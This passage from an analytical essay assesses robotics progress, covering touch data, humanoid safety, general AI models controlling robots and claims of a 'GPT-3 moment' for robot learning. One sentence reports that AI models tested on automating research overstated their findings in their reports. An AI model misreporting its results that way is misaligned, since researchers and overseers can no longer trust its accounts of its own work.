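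Touch recordings are still scarce. *Human-Centric Transferable Tactile Pre-Training for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2026) introduced a 160-hour dataset in July, and *TouchScale* (2026) introduced a 500-hour one in October. *FTP-1* (2026) pooled about 3,000 hours from 26 sources and 21 types of sensor. Han and colleagues collected 5,000 hours, but the largest video collections are about 200 times as long.

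Robots may not need as much touch data as video, though. When Han and colleagues added their touch network to LingBot-VLA on five of the tasks, average success rose from 56% to 70% with 1,000 hours of touch pretraining and to 81% with 4,000. The next thousand hours added less than one percentage point. Gains may have levelled off because the network was small, as a larger version kept improving in other tests.

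### Hands and wear

The two-fingered gripper dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand. Schunk, a German manufacturer, sells more than 1,000 kinds of gripper with parallel jaws. Researchers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

Newer robot hands can sense more. Paxton notes that Figure's latest humanoid has touch sensors and cameras in its hands, and that 1X can measure force through the tendons that move NEO's joints. The Chinese start-up Sharpa has shown a robot with touch sensors dealing blackjack, though under remote control. But Holson told Scientific American that touch sensors are still delicate and expensive.

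Laboratory tests show little about how long such hands last. The comparison in the table above took about 6,200 trials across two hand models. A worker who repeats a ten-second job throughout an eight-hour shift does it almost 2,900 times, so the whole experiment equals little more than two shifts of work.

Longer use has also revealed faults in other parts of the body that a teleoperation test lasting a few minutes would have missed. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, works for 5 to 15 minutes and then needs about 10 minutes to cool down, according to an analyst cited by Understanding AI. After thousands of steps without trouble, some of Agility's robots began to fall over when they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg had been flexing until crouching disconnected a cable.

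Many jobs don't require a humanlike hand. Ambi's machines sort parcels with suction cups, and Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said in a Deccan Herald profile of Brooks that general-purpose robots can be valuable without human-level dexterity. This is a good reason to expect useful products before anyone builds a robot hand as capable as a person's. It gives less support to a company's promise of a robot that can do most everyday manual tasks, because some of them, such as fastening buttons, require more dexterity.

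### What happens when a large robot falls

Brooks also argues that walking humanoids are too dangerous for people to stand near. They use powerful motors to constantly correct their balance. When one stumbles, its motors may throw a leg forward at high speed, and if the correction fails, the leg hits whatever is in the way. Cutting the power then doesn't help much, because the leg is already moving.

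Larger robots are much more dangerous. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight (2³), so a leg moving at the same speed carries eight times as much energy. The energy released when the robot falls depends on its height as well as its mass, so it increases 16-fold. A full-size humanoid may therefore be dangerous to stand beside even if a half-size one is safe. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size robot while it walks.

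Agility keeps its working humanoids in enclosures, away from people, and plans to let them out once they can slow down or stop when someone comes near. But stopping safely is harder on two legs than on wheels, because most legged robots fall over if their motors lose power. 1X made NEO light, at 66 pounds (30 kilograms), with tendons that limit sudden movements. Even so, Understanding AI reports that the company has excluded families with young children from its 2026 home tests.

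A wheeled base avoids most of this danger because it stays upright without power. Holson favours wheeled robots with arms for that reason, though they can't climb stairs. So the risk of falling is a much stronger objection to humanoids than to general-purpose robots as a whole. According to Understanding AI, companies will probably make legged robots safe eventually, but faster progress in AI won't necessarily help them do it.

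## The view that general AI will carry robots forward

Much of what robots lack is software, although better AI won't solve physical problems such as making a heavy robot land softly. Holders of the fourth view expect general advances in AI to provide that software, even if recordings of physical work stay scarce. *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), concedes that better chatbots haven't usually led to better robots. The small vision-language models inside most VLAs are already good enough at interpreting instructions and recognising objects. But a sufficiently capable general model might control robots itself, or greatly improve how developers train robot models. Either would bypass the scaling curves described earlier, so those curves might underestimate how fast robots could improve.

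General models also use far more computation in training. Epoch AI finds that the largest models for robot manipulation typically train with about 1% of the computation that leading models in other fields use.

A third possibility is a new kind of AI that learns to control an unfamiliar body after a little practice, as a person does with a digger. Each route would get around the data gap differently. A general model would apply what it learned from text and images, AI researchers would find better training methods, and a faster learner would need fewer recordings.

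### Why Unitree's founder changed his mind

In July 2026, Irving Chen, a regional director at Unitree, said that language models had not yet proved as powerful with hardware as in the virtual world, according to KrASIA's *China's Unitree says "GPT moment" for robots remains years away* (2026). Wang Xingxing, another Unitree executive, said in August that the ChatGPT moment might still be a decade away, The Next Web reports.

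OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, in September. On 12 October Wang told an audience in Shanghai that a GPT-7 released next year "could directly crack the problems of" embodied intelligence, the Chinese industry's usual name for AI that controls robots (translation from TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*). Ten days later he said physical AI was already showing signs of being cracked, according to 界面's *宇树科技王兴兴：目前物理AI已经看到被击穿的苗头* (2026).

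Wang's evidence includes Unitree's own tests. With no special training, a robot running Astra identified the colours on a palette, changed paints and cleaned its brush, according to DoNews's *具身大脑行业迎来“终极反派”* (2026). The result is impressive for a general model, but without a success rate it doesn't show how reliably the robot can paint.

Wang wants AI to write the code for robot models, train them and deploy them, while people score the results. But he says that data from real robots are still crucial for the last few centimetres of a task, 胡 (2026) reports in *“GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？*. Unitree also still develops its own models. One of them, with only 4 billion weights, scored 82 against Astra's 69 on a test of spatial understanding, according to 智东西's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

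Unitree mainly sells robot bodies, which would become more useful if anyone could rent an AI model to control them. According to DoNews, Peng Zhihui, a co-founder of Unitree's rival AgiBot, argues that good bodies will matter whether or not general models succeed.

### A general model as the controller

*Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares a general model controlling a robot to a puppeteer. The model would run in the cloud and could operate any robot whose sensors and motors it could access. Developers wouldn't need to customise a model for each machine, and a single update could improve all of them. Isola accepts that dedicated software still controls any particular robot much better, and that general models are slow and may be less reliable. He expects general models to change how quickly robots everywhere gain new abilities.

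Tests in 2025 gave little reason to expect this soon. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, tested planning separately from skilled movement by putting language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with no arms. Digitimes lists GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 among the six models, and search, route planning and social interaction among the skills tested. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models were weakest at spatial planning and understanding people, so skilled movement wasn't the only obstacle.

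Nine months later, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a simulated arm with kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The models had to use camera images and force readings to choose every movement, and the simulator paused while they did so. They succeeded between 0 and 5.5% of the time.

Much of the difficulty lay in working out where things were. The team added a cursor that a model could move over the camera image to identify the object at that point and its distance. On ten of the tasks, this raised the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview from 6% to 32%. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports about 85% on the same family of tasks for an agent built on Claude, but that agent could read the simulator's internal data, which a real robot can't do.

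Astra did much better from images alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn, the model receives three camera images and the position of each gripper, and replies with target coordinates and a target angle for a gripper. Conventional software calculates the joint movements and carries them out. The model then receives new images and a measurement of how far the gripper ended up from its target.

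Astra succeeded in 22.5% of its 2,100 attempts, more than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9% of attempts with the same set-up. This looks like the kind of jump that the fourth view predicts, although two models aren't enough to show how suddenly the ability appeared. The table compares Astra's success rates with the best result among the nine highest-ranked trained policies.

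| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 4.3% |
| Varied scenes | 30.5% | 17.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 20.4% |

Astra arranged number blocks to make the largest number in 60% of attempts, while no trained policy reached 5%. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best trained policy did 59% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the trained policies didn't have.

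### Combining a general model with a trained one

Astra's weaknesses are mostly in skills that models learn from robot data. The robot maker Galbot therefore paired it with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). π0.5 proposed each series of movements, and Astra either accepted the first part or substituted its own movements. On ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra succeeded 26% of the time alone and 48% with π0.5, which supplied about 86% of the movements.

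With simulated multi-fingered hands, Astra scored 17 out of 100 alone, π0.5 scored 44, and the two together scored 62. Galbot had fine-tuned π0.5 for this test on 100 demonstrations of each task. So for dexterous work, a general model can make robot data more useful but doesn't yet replace it.

On ten simpler tasks, mostly picking up and placing objects with one arm, Astra alone succeeded 98% of the time. π0.5, which hadn't been trained on those tasks, reached 36%, and pairing the two was slightly worse than Astra alone. If the results hold on physical robots, developers may not need to record much more data for tasks of this kind.

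### From simulation to physical robots

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports the highest RoboDojo score, a success rate of 81.9%. Before the test, Astra studied the available demonstrations and wrote itself notes and reusable code. It could also take up to ten times the usual number of steps, and an attempt took more than three hours on average. Even on a much easier benchmark, each attempt took nearly an hour, used about a million tokens and cost roughly a dollar.

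The same study tested Astra on eight physical robots, without demonstrations and usually with an hour per attempt. People supplied information such as joint limits and camera positions, and sometimes advice on where to grip. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one of the arms and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. Extra attempts in simulation use only time and computing, but on a physical robot they can also break something. Zhang and colleagues stopped their own hardware tests after Astra's commands damaged equipment.

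One of the successes shows what a general model might add. On a single-armed robot, the mouth of a vase was out of the wrist camera's view, and Astra dropped a flower beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera showed the vase, then put the flower in. Teleoperated recordings rarely include moving an arm to get a better view, because the operator can usually see the scene directly.

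Speed is a more basic obstacle for walking. Berman and colleagues estimate that directly controlling a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. In Galbot's tests, a 30-second walking run needed 250 calls to Astra at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours. The run was possible only because the simulation paused during each call. Developers can avoid this problem by leaving balance to a fast, ready-made controller. With Unitree's own walking software, Astra successfully steered a physical humanoid in all three trials.

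### AI systems as robotics researchers

A model that is too slow to balance a robot may still be able to write a program that balances it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much Claude helped people with this kind of programming. Eight Anthropic researchers, none of them roboticists, split into two teams and tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed more tasks and took about half as long.

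In the follow-up, *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) let Claude Opus 4.7 do the programming alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. Claude finished the four tasks that both teams had completed, including connecting to the camera, in under 10 minutes. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361. But Claude's program couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back, and neither could the teams' programs. A colleague with more robotics experience wrote one that worked.

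The robot dog could already walk, so Project Fetch tested how well Claude could use existing skills. Berman and colleagues also asked models to create new skills. They gave each model four hours and a graphics processor to train a controller for a simulated legged robot by reinforcement learning. The model had to design the practice environment and the reward function, the formula that scores each attempt. Newer Claude models generally trained better controllers than older ones. But no model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor, whether it trained a controller or wrote one directly.

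*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a much more advanced form of this. AI systems first automate AI research and become superintelligent, then design robots and organise mass production, including in converted car factories. In this scenario, researchers don't have to solve the data problem in robotics first, because the decisive advances happen in data centres.

AI systems are already good at much of the engineering this would require. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. On its new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models succeed about half the time at work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Writing a simulator or tuning a controller inside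 one is similar work, since a computer can score each attempt.

Inventing a new method is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to find a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their findings in their reports. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise argues that success on easily checked tasks doesn't show that agents can do open-ended research. Robotics needs both kinds of work. An agent could probably tune an existing touch sensor's software today, but finding a better way for robots to learn from touch is closer to the task the models did badly on in Epoch AI's test.

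### A learner that needs less practice

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and the brain, argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) that most of the human brain learns from scratch. On this view, the cortex starts with a powerful way of learning but almost no knowledge of the world. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he predicts that a future kind of AI, unlike today's language models, will work on similar principles and need far less computing power to train.

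If Byrnes is right, the reading comparison behind the 100,000-year data gap has little bearing on how much data robots will ultimately need. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, less than a quarter of the hours of recordings behind GEN-1. That person can learn to drive a car or fly a drone within weeks, though neither resembles a human body. The brain is evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't show how to build such a learner or how much evolution helped by providing reflexes, senses and the shape of the hand. Nobody has yet built the kind of AI Byrnes describes, so no robot experiment can test his prediction.

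Today's models show some ability to learn quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar games, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested. But the games have exact rules, so this result may not carry over to robots, which must handle friction and soft objects that are hard to describe exactly.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing Astra on a new body by reversing the directions in which its commands moved the grippers. Astra still solved four of eight pick-up problems that it could normally solve, and in one of them it wrote that it had confused forwards and backwards. Across 34 tasks, showing Astra one demonstration with images and gripper positions lowered its success rate from 22.9% to 17.9%, and a text description of the same movements lowered it to 12.9%. Astra may have copied positions that were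 wrong for the new scene. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, studying many demonstrations in advance raised success on four simulated humanoid tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%, but this again depends on somebody having recorded the task.

### Moravec's paradox

The main objection to all three routes is older than language models. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility".

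Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built large parts of the brain for these tasks, which work so well that we barely notice them. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because we are not yet very good at it. How hard a skill feels is a poor guide to how much computation it takes, so an AI that can prove theorems may still be far from being able to button a shirt.

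Astra's results fit this pattern well, since it can solve equations with blocks but can't put a tube in a rack. They also show that the paradox isn't a fixed barrier, because a model built for general use now picks up and places objects quite reliably.

People who expect AI to automate research have a stronger reply. Evolution took so long partly because it searched blindly, and a superhuman researcher could find better methods much faster. Han and colleagues' touch network and Shi and colleagues' correction for operators' speeds show that a good method can substitute for a lot of extra data. If AI systems found improvements like these every week, robots might advance quickly with existing recordings.

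But somebody has to test the improvements on real robots. At two minutes each, including putting the objects back, the roughly 6,200 real-robot trials in Han and colleagues' comparison would take more than 200 hours. Berman and colleagues couldn't run many trials on their physical robot dog because real-world tests happen one after another. Suppose a robotics project takes six months for ideas, code and training, and another six for physical tests. Making the first half a hundred times faster would shorten the project by slightly less than half.

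Better researchers could need fewer tests, and a company with a hundred robots could finish those 6,200 trials in an afternoon. For experiments that can run side by side, the physical limit would then be mostly money. That limit would be harder to avoid when engineers have to build a new hand, check a simulator against real contact forces or find out what happens when a robot works near people. A hand meant to last 2,000 hours of use takes nearly three months to test at normal speed, even running day and night.

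## Whether robots have reached an equivalent of GPT-3

Astra, a general-purpose model, scored 25 times as high as GPT-5.5 on RoboDojo, which may be a sudden jump in capability. In August 2026, before Astra's release, Generalist announced another candidate, GEN-1.5, a model trained on recordings of physical work. GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting a few seconds, with no further training. Generalist compares this with GPT-3's ability to pick up a language task from examples in its input. People use GEN-1.5 and GPT-3 in very similar ways, but the evidence for GEN-1.5 is much narrower.

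### How GEN-1.5 follows a demonstration

To show the robot how to unscrew a jar lid, a person unscrews one with a pair of handheld grippers. This produces a recording of 3 to 12 seconds that pairs sensor readings with the grippers' movements. The model, GEN-1.5, works from a 30-second window of video and other sensor data, and Generalist AI inserts the recording into that window. The remaining 18 to 27 seconds hold the robot's own recent observations, which update as it works. The model uses the whole window to predict the robot's next movements, at 100 a second.

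The model's weights don't change. The model continues the sequence it is given, much as a language model will answer a second question after being shown a first question and its answer. The robot can't simply replay the recorded movements, because the new jar may be a different size or in a different place.

Generalist says it didn't train the model to do this. In pretraining, GEN-1.5 learned from unbroken stretches of work, without the abrupt cut that an inserted demonstration creates. The company isn't sure why the ability appeared, but one of its guesses is that physical work is repetitive. As an example, the journalist Li Yuan writes in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (2026) that someone who has tightened one screw usually tightens another. Predicting what a worker does next therefore often means repeating the last few seconds in a slightly different place.

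Robots had learned from single examples before GEN-1.5. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a 2018 system that learned from human videos and a 2024 system that used an ordinary language model to process demonstrations as lists of key points. According to Generalist, earlier systems, including some by its own team, were limited to a few variations of a task or to particular objects, types of task or sensors. It presents GEN-1.5 as the first system to learn from single examples across a wide range of physical tasks.

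### What Generalist measured

The main test covered ten short tasks, including handling zips, opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. With one demonstration in its context window, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average. Generalist also fine-tuned the model on five minutes of recordings per task, or about 50 demonstrations. After ten gradient steps (small adjustments of the weights), average success rose to 83%. Adapting earlier robot models could take tens of thousands of steps. In another test, a single step on one minute of recordings gave 66.5% success on a held-out task.

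Generalist reports a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for the 59% figure but not how many trials it ran. If it ran ten per task, the true average could be anywhere between about 49% and 69% because of chance alone. Even 49% would be remarkable for a robot with no training on the task, but the uncertainty makes small differences between GEN-1.5 and other models hard to interpret.

Some demonstrations came from a simulator, although the pretraining data contained no simulation. The real robot followed them with objects of different sizes and in different positions. In some cases it also copied a person who did the task with bare hands in front of its cameras. When Generalist put two demonstrations in the context window, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it, the robot did both in a row and added regrasps that neither demonstration contained. Generalist gives no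 success rates for these results.

The best-known videos show improvised tools. Generalist fine-tuned the model on five minutes of people using a brush to sweep a block into a bowl, then replaced the brush with other objects. The robot swept with a banana when given one, and used a dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. Because the model had been fine-tuned on the task, the videos are evidence of flexibility within a familiar task, not of learning from one demonstration.

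Radical Ventures writes that the model "had never seen these tools before". Generalist claims only that it searched descriptions of about 1.9 million scenes in its pretraining data and, to the best of its knowledge, none showed a dustpan used in this way.

### How the results compare with GPT-3's

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in its input. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2%. On CoQA, which tests answers to questions in a conversation, it scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 out of 100.

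Generalist quotes averages for GPT-3 of roughly 45% with one example and 65% with about 100. GEN-1.5's higher averages of 59% and 83% aren't comparable with these, because an average depends on how hard the chosen tasks are. Brown and colleagues warn that their average for GPT-3 over 42 benchmarks isn't "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark".

The 83% also isn't comparable to GPT-3's few-shot results, because GEN-1.5 reached it through fine-tuning. Only the 59% came from few-shot learning, the ability that made GPT-3 famous.

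| | GPT-3 | GEN-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples per task, weights unchanged | none, one, or typically 10 to 100 | one |
| Range of tests | over two dozen datasets, plus newly devised tasks | ten short manipulation tasks |
| Model sizes compared | eight, from 125 million to 175 billion weights | none published for one-shot learning |
| Check for test material in the training data | systematic study, with doubtful results marked or left out | search of scene descriptions for tasks similar to the brush task |
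| Who could test it | outsiders, through an online service | main results all from Generalist |

The biggest difference between GPT-3 and GEN-1.5 is breadth. GPT-3's tests included translation, arithmetic and using a made-up word in a sentence, and Brown and colleagues reported that it still did badly on some kinds of task. GEN-1.5's ten tasks vary, but all are brief jobs for a pair of grippers. Nobody has shown how well it handles cloth, liquids or heavy objects after one demonstration.

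The robot tasks are short, but this only somewhat weakens the comparison, since some of GPT-3's tasks, such as answering trivia questions, were short too. However, GPT-3 could also write whole news articles that readers had difficulty telling from human ones, and many useful physical jobs take minutes.

S1, a rival model that Skild AI announced the same month, is aimed at those longer jobs. Skild's tasks last up to ten minutes and have dozens of steps. S1 can follow a video of a person doing a task, again with no change to its weights. "You just add a video of a human doing something in the prompt," Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, said in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (Wessling, 2026). On tasks it hadn't seen, S1 scored 66%, against 9% for an equivalent model given written instructions, according to *Skild AI launches S1* (van Weelie, 2026).

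The 66% score averages progress over a task's steps and includes attempts in which a person helped the robot recover, as The Rundown AI points out, so it doesn't mean that the robot finished two jobs in three. Skild's comparison with fine-tuning is more informative. The company estimates that fine-tuning would need about 380 teleoperated demonstrations, or 50 to 100 hours of work, to match one video. Fine-tuning on 2,000 demonstrations reached 86%, so a company that needs the best performance would still have to collect data.

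GPT-3 had the advantage that outsiders could test it. OpenAI withheld its code, which *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) criticises as an obstacle to replication, but offered an online service through which people could try their own tasks and find failures that OpenAI hadn't reported. Li notes that Generalist hasn't published enough for anyone to reproduce GEN-1.5, and van Weelie notes that Skild released S1 without weights, an online service or a paper. Robot models are admittedly harder to make available for outside testing, because a tester also needs a suitable robot.

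### Whether the robot learns a task or recognises it

A few seconds of recording can't teach a robot how to grip a lid and turn it. Generalist describes the process as closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. Generalist's recordings very probably include people opening jars and zips. The company says it didn't deliberately put the ten tasks into the data, but that doesn't show they were absent.

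The same doubt applied to GPT-3. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from its examples or recognises one it met in training. Later research suggested that recognition plays a large part. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* cites a 2022 finding that language models learn more from the format of their examples and the range of possible answers than from how questions and answers are paired. So even if GEN-1.5 mostly recognises tasks, the comparison with GPT-3 may still hold. Recognition would also be enough for practical uses such as warehouse work, as long as the new job resembled something in the training data.

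But the robot might also have managed some tasks without a demonstration. If the only thing on the table is a closed pouch, unzipping it is an obvious thing to try. In one of Generalist's videos, the robot is shown how to unzip a pouch and then how to take money out of it. The pouch would have been open by the second task, so the robot could have picked up a clue from the scene. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, and one example added less than four percentage points. Generalist hasn't published the robot's success rate without demonstrations on its ten tasks, so we can't tell how much of the 59% came from the demonstrations.

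Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* They trained a policy on up to 2,000 computer-generated drawings, then had it copy new drawings made by people onto a board turned to a different angle. The board was blank, so it gave no clue about what to draw. In simulation, a policy that received a full demonstration had 80.7% lower error than one that saw only the finished picture. On a real robot arm, the reduction was 47.9%.

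The number of different drawings in training mattered more than the number of demonstrations of each. At each step, the policy looked up the part of the demonstration that matched its own progress. It drew less accurately when the team removed the recorded movements or kept less than one image per second.

Patel and colleagues also trained policies on just three ways of folding laundry. A policy given a written instruction succeeded in 74 of 75 attempts, while one given a demonstration succeeded in 59. Most of the second policy's failures were wrong folds. With so few tasks to learn from, it had apparently not learned to follow the demonstrator's actions closely enough.

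This suggests that GEN-1.5's ability depends on the variety of its recordings, and that a company couldn't reproduce it by recording the same few jobs for longer. But this doesn't explain why GEN-1.5 developed the ability without being trained for it, because Patel and colleagues trained their policy to use demonstrations from the start.

### Shirts and air fryers in π0.7

Physical Intelligence reported a different kind of generalisation in April 2026. Its model π0.7 follows written instructions, which puts it closer to GPT-3's results when given no examples. The company labelled its training recordings by speed, quality and mistakes so that π0.7 could learn from clumsy attempts without copying them. When the robot is working, the software sets these labels to fast, high-quality and free of mistakes. A second model can also generate images of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

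In one test, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. Physical Intelligence had collected no laundry data on those arms, and most of its folding data came from smaller, lighter ones. With the generated pictures, the robot succeeded 80% of the time and scored 85.6% of the available points. Ten teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of experience but had also never folded shirts with the large arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time and scored 90.9% of the points.

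The robot also changed its technique. People operating the small arms often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms better. The comparison with people is fair for a first attempt, but each operator had no practice and only three attempts, and would presumably have improved with more. The shirts also started flat on the table, which removed one of the harder parts of doing laundry.

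Besides folding, which was a familiar task on an unfamiliar robot, Physical Intelligence tested tasks for which it had collected no robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping headphones with a cloth. π0.7 could do these short tasks when asked. It couldn't load an air fryer from a single request, but it could when a person talked it through each step, such as opening the drawer or picking up the sweet potato. The company then used records of this coaching to train a model to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well with the model as with a person.

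Physical Intelligence puts success on unfamiliar tasks, or familiar tasks on unfamiliar robots, at 60% to 80%, compared with over 90% on many familiar ones. It admits that it can't be sure which tasks are new, because a related skill may appear in the data under another label, or in passing while somebody does something else. The same problem limits Generalist's search for dustpans, which relied on descriptions of scenes. Physical Intelligence argues that generalisation consists of recombining known skills, and customers may not care much whether a robot is doing that or something entirely new.

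Varied data also helped π0.7, which did clearly worse at new tasks when the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks was removed than when a random fifth was. So two companies with quite different methods got robots to do short, unfamiliar tasks more often than not, and broad data seems to have been the reason in both cases. Together, the two results are better evidence of a general advance than either alone.

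### How steady progress can look sudden

The earlier example of a shirt that takes ten moves to fold also applies to GEN-1.5. If a job consists of ten short tasks and the robot can't recover from a failure, a robot that succeeds at each task 59% of the time will finish about one job in 200. At 83% per task, it will finish about one in six.

Recovering from failures greatly raises a robot's chance of finishing a job. If a job has 20 steps, each succeeds with probability p, and any failure ends the job, the chance of finishing is p²⁰, again assuming that failures are independent. If the robot notices a share r of its failures and can retry each of those once, with the same probability of success, the chance becomes (p + (1 − p)rp)²⁰.

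| Success per step | No recovery | Retries half of its failures | Retries every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 32% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |

Learning to retry can therefore help as much as a large gain in skill. A robot that gets 90% of its steps right and can retry each failed step once finishes as many jobs as one that gets 99% right and never retries. But some failures, such as a dropped glass, can't be retried, so the right-hand column is an upper limit for one retry per step.

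Real failures aren't independent either. Suppose a robot fails at every step with one slippery fabric, which makes up a tenth of the laundry, and never fails with anything else. Its average success rate per step is 90%, and it also finishes 90% of the jobs, which is more than it would finish if its failures were independent. Compounding errors can instead lower the share of jobs it finishes. A slightly crooked fold may count as a success but make the next fold harder, so success rates measured on separate steps can overstate how often the robot finishes the whole job.

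The 2022–2023 dispute over emergent abilities, described earlier, was largely about whether counting only finished tasks makes smooth progress look sudden. The choice of models to compare can have the same effect. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-3's ability to learn from a few examples was mostly absent from GPT-2, which was less than a hundredth of its size. GPT-2 had scored 55 on CoQA, while GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples. Someone who had used only those two models would have seen a leap. But Brown and colleagues also trained seven models smaller than GPT-3, and on most tasks performance rose fairly smoothly with size.

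GEN-1.5 may have a similar history. As pretraining went on, Generalist found that the model could learn new tasks in hundreds of gradient steps, then tens, then one. The team tried it with no gradient steps only after that. Earlier versions might have succeeded 20% or 40% of the time from one demonstration without anyone checking. The error in predicting movements also kept falling over the eight months, as GEN-0's scaling law would suggest. The team's surprise at the ability therefore doesn't show that it arrived suddenly.

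### How researchers and investors responded

Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, called learning a task from one demonstration a "holy grail" of robotics and said GEN-1.5 was the best result so far. Li reports that it reminded him of using GPT-3 for the first time. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, was "cautiously optimistic". He thinks the repetition and the recovered mistakes in human recordings may explain the ability. He also warned that the ability depends on how far a new task is from the pretraining data, which is the main thing Generalist's test doesn't measure.

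NVIDIA has invested in Generalist, so Fan's caution is stronger evidence than praise from him would be. Radical Ventures writes that researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and other laboratories hailed a "GPT-3 moment for robotics", but it doesn't name the researchers. Radical led Generalist's funding round in June 2026, two months before the announcement. The round raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*). Joe Lonsdale, whose firm 8VC took part in the round, used the same label in a podcast with Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence.

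Generalist had already made the comparison in April, when it said that its models had reached a GPT-3-style inflection point with GEN-1, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in the forum post *The 99% success rate of the Robotic company Generalist's GEN-1 model*. It meant then that some tasks were becoming reliable enough to be commercially useful, which has little to do with learning from one example. Generalist applied the comparison to two very different achievements within five months, so the comparison isn't very strict.

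*Watch Once, Learn Fast* (Harvey, 2026) raises a different objection, that GEN-1.5 doesn't keep what it learns from a demonstration because its weights don't change. The same was true of GPT-3, and in practice a company could save its demonstrations and load the right one for each job. But the robot wouldn't get better at a job by repeating it, and each saved demonstration takes up part of a memory only 30 seconds long.

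### Tests that would settle the comparison

The simplest useful test would keep the scene the same and change the demonstration. With a closed drawer, a cup and a block on a table, a tester would show the robot either how to open the drawer or how to put the block in the cup, then repeat the trials with no demonstration. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also starts from whether behaviour changes appropriately when only the teaching changes. It adds that the robot should preserve how the person did the task where that matters. For example, if the person showed the robot how to hold a cup by the handle, a robot that puts the cup in the right place but holds it differently has still failed.

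Outsiders should choose the test tasks, preferably after pretraining has ended. The tasks could include arbitrary rules that nobody would follow by accident in a home or warehouse, such as moving blocks in a particular colour order and turning each one upside down. If the model succeeded on ordinary tasks but failed on these, that would suggest it mainly recognises what it has seen. GPT-3 took a similar test in which it had to use invented words.

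Simulated tests already have most of the right controls. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (2026) compares methods on tasks kept out of training, using the same demonstrations and starting positions for each method. It runs every task with three different demonstrations and 50 starting positions, for 450 attempts per group of tasks, and also tests models that receive no demonstration. At two minutes per attempt, 450 attempts on a real robot would take 15 hours, which is feasible for a company worth $2 billion.

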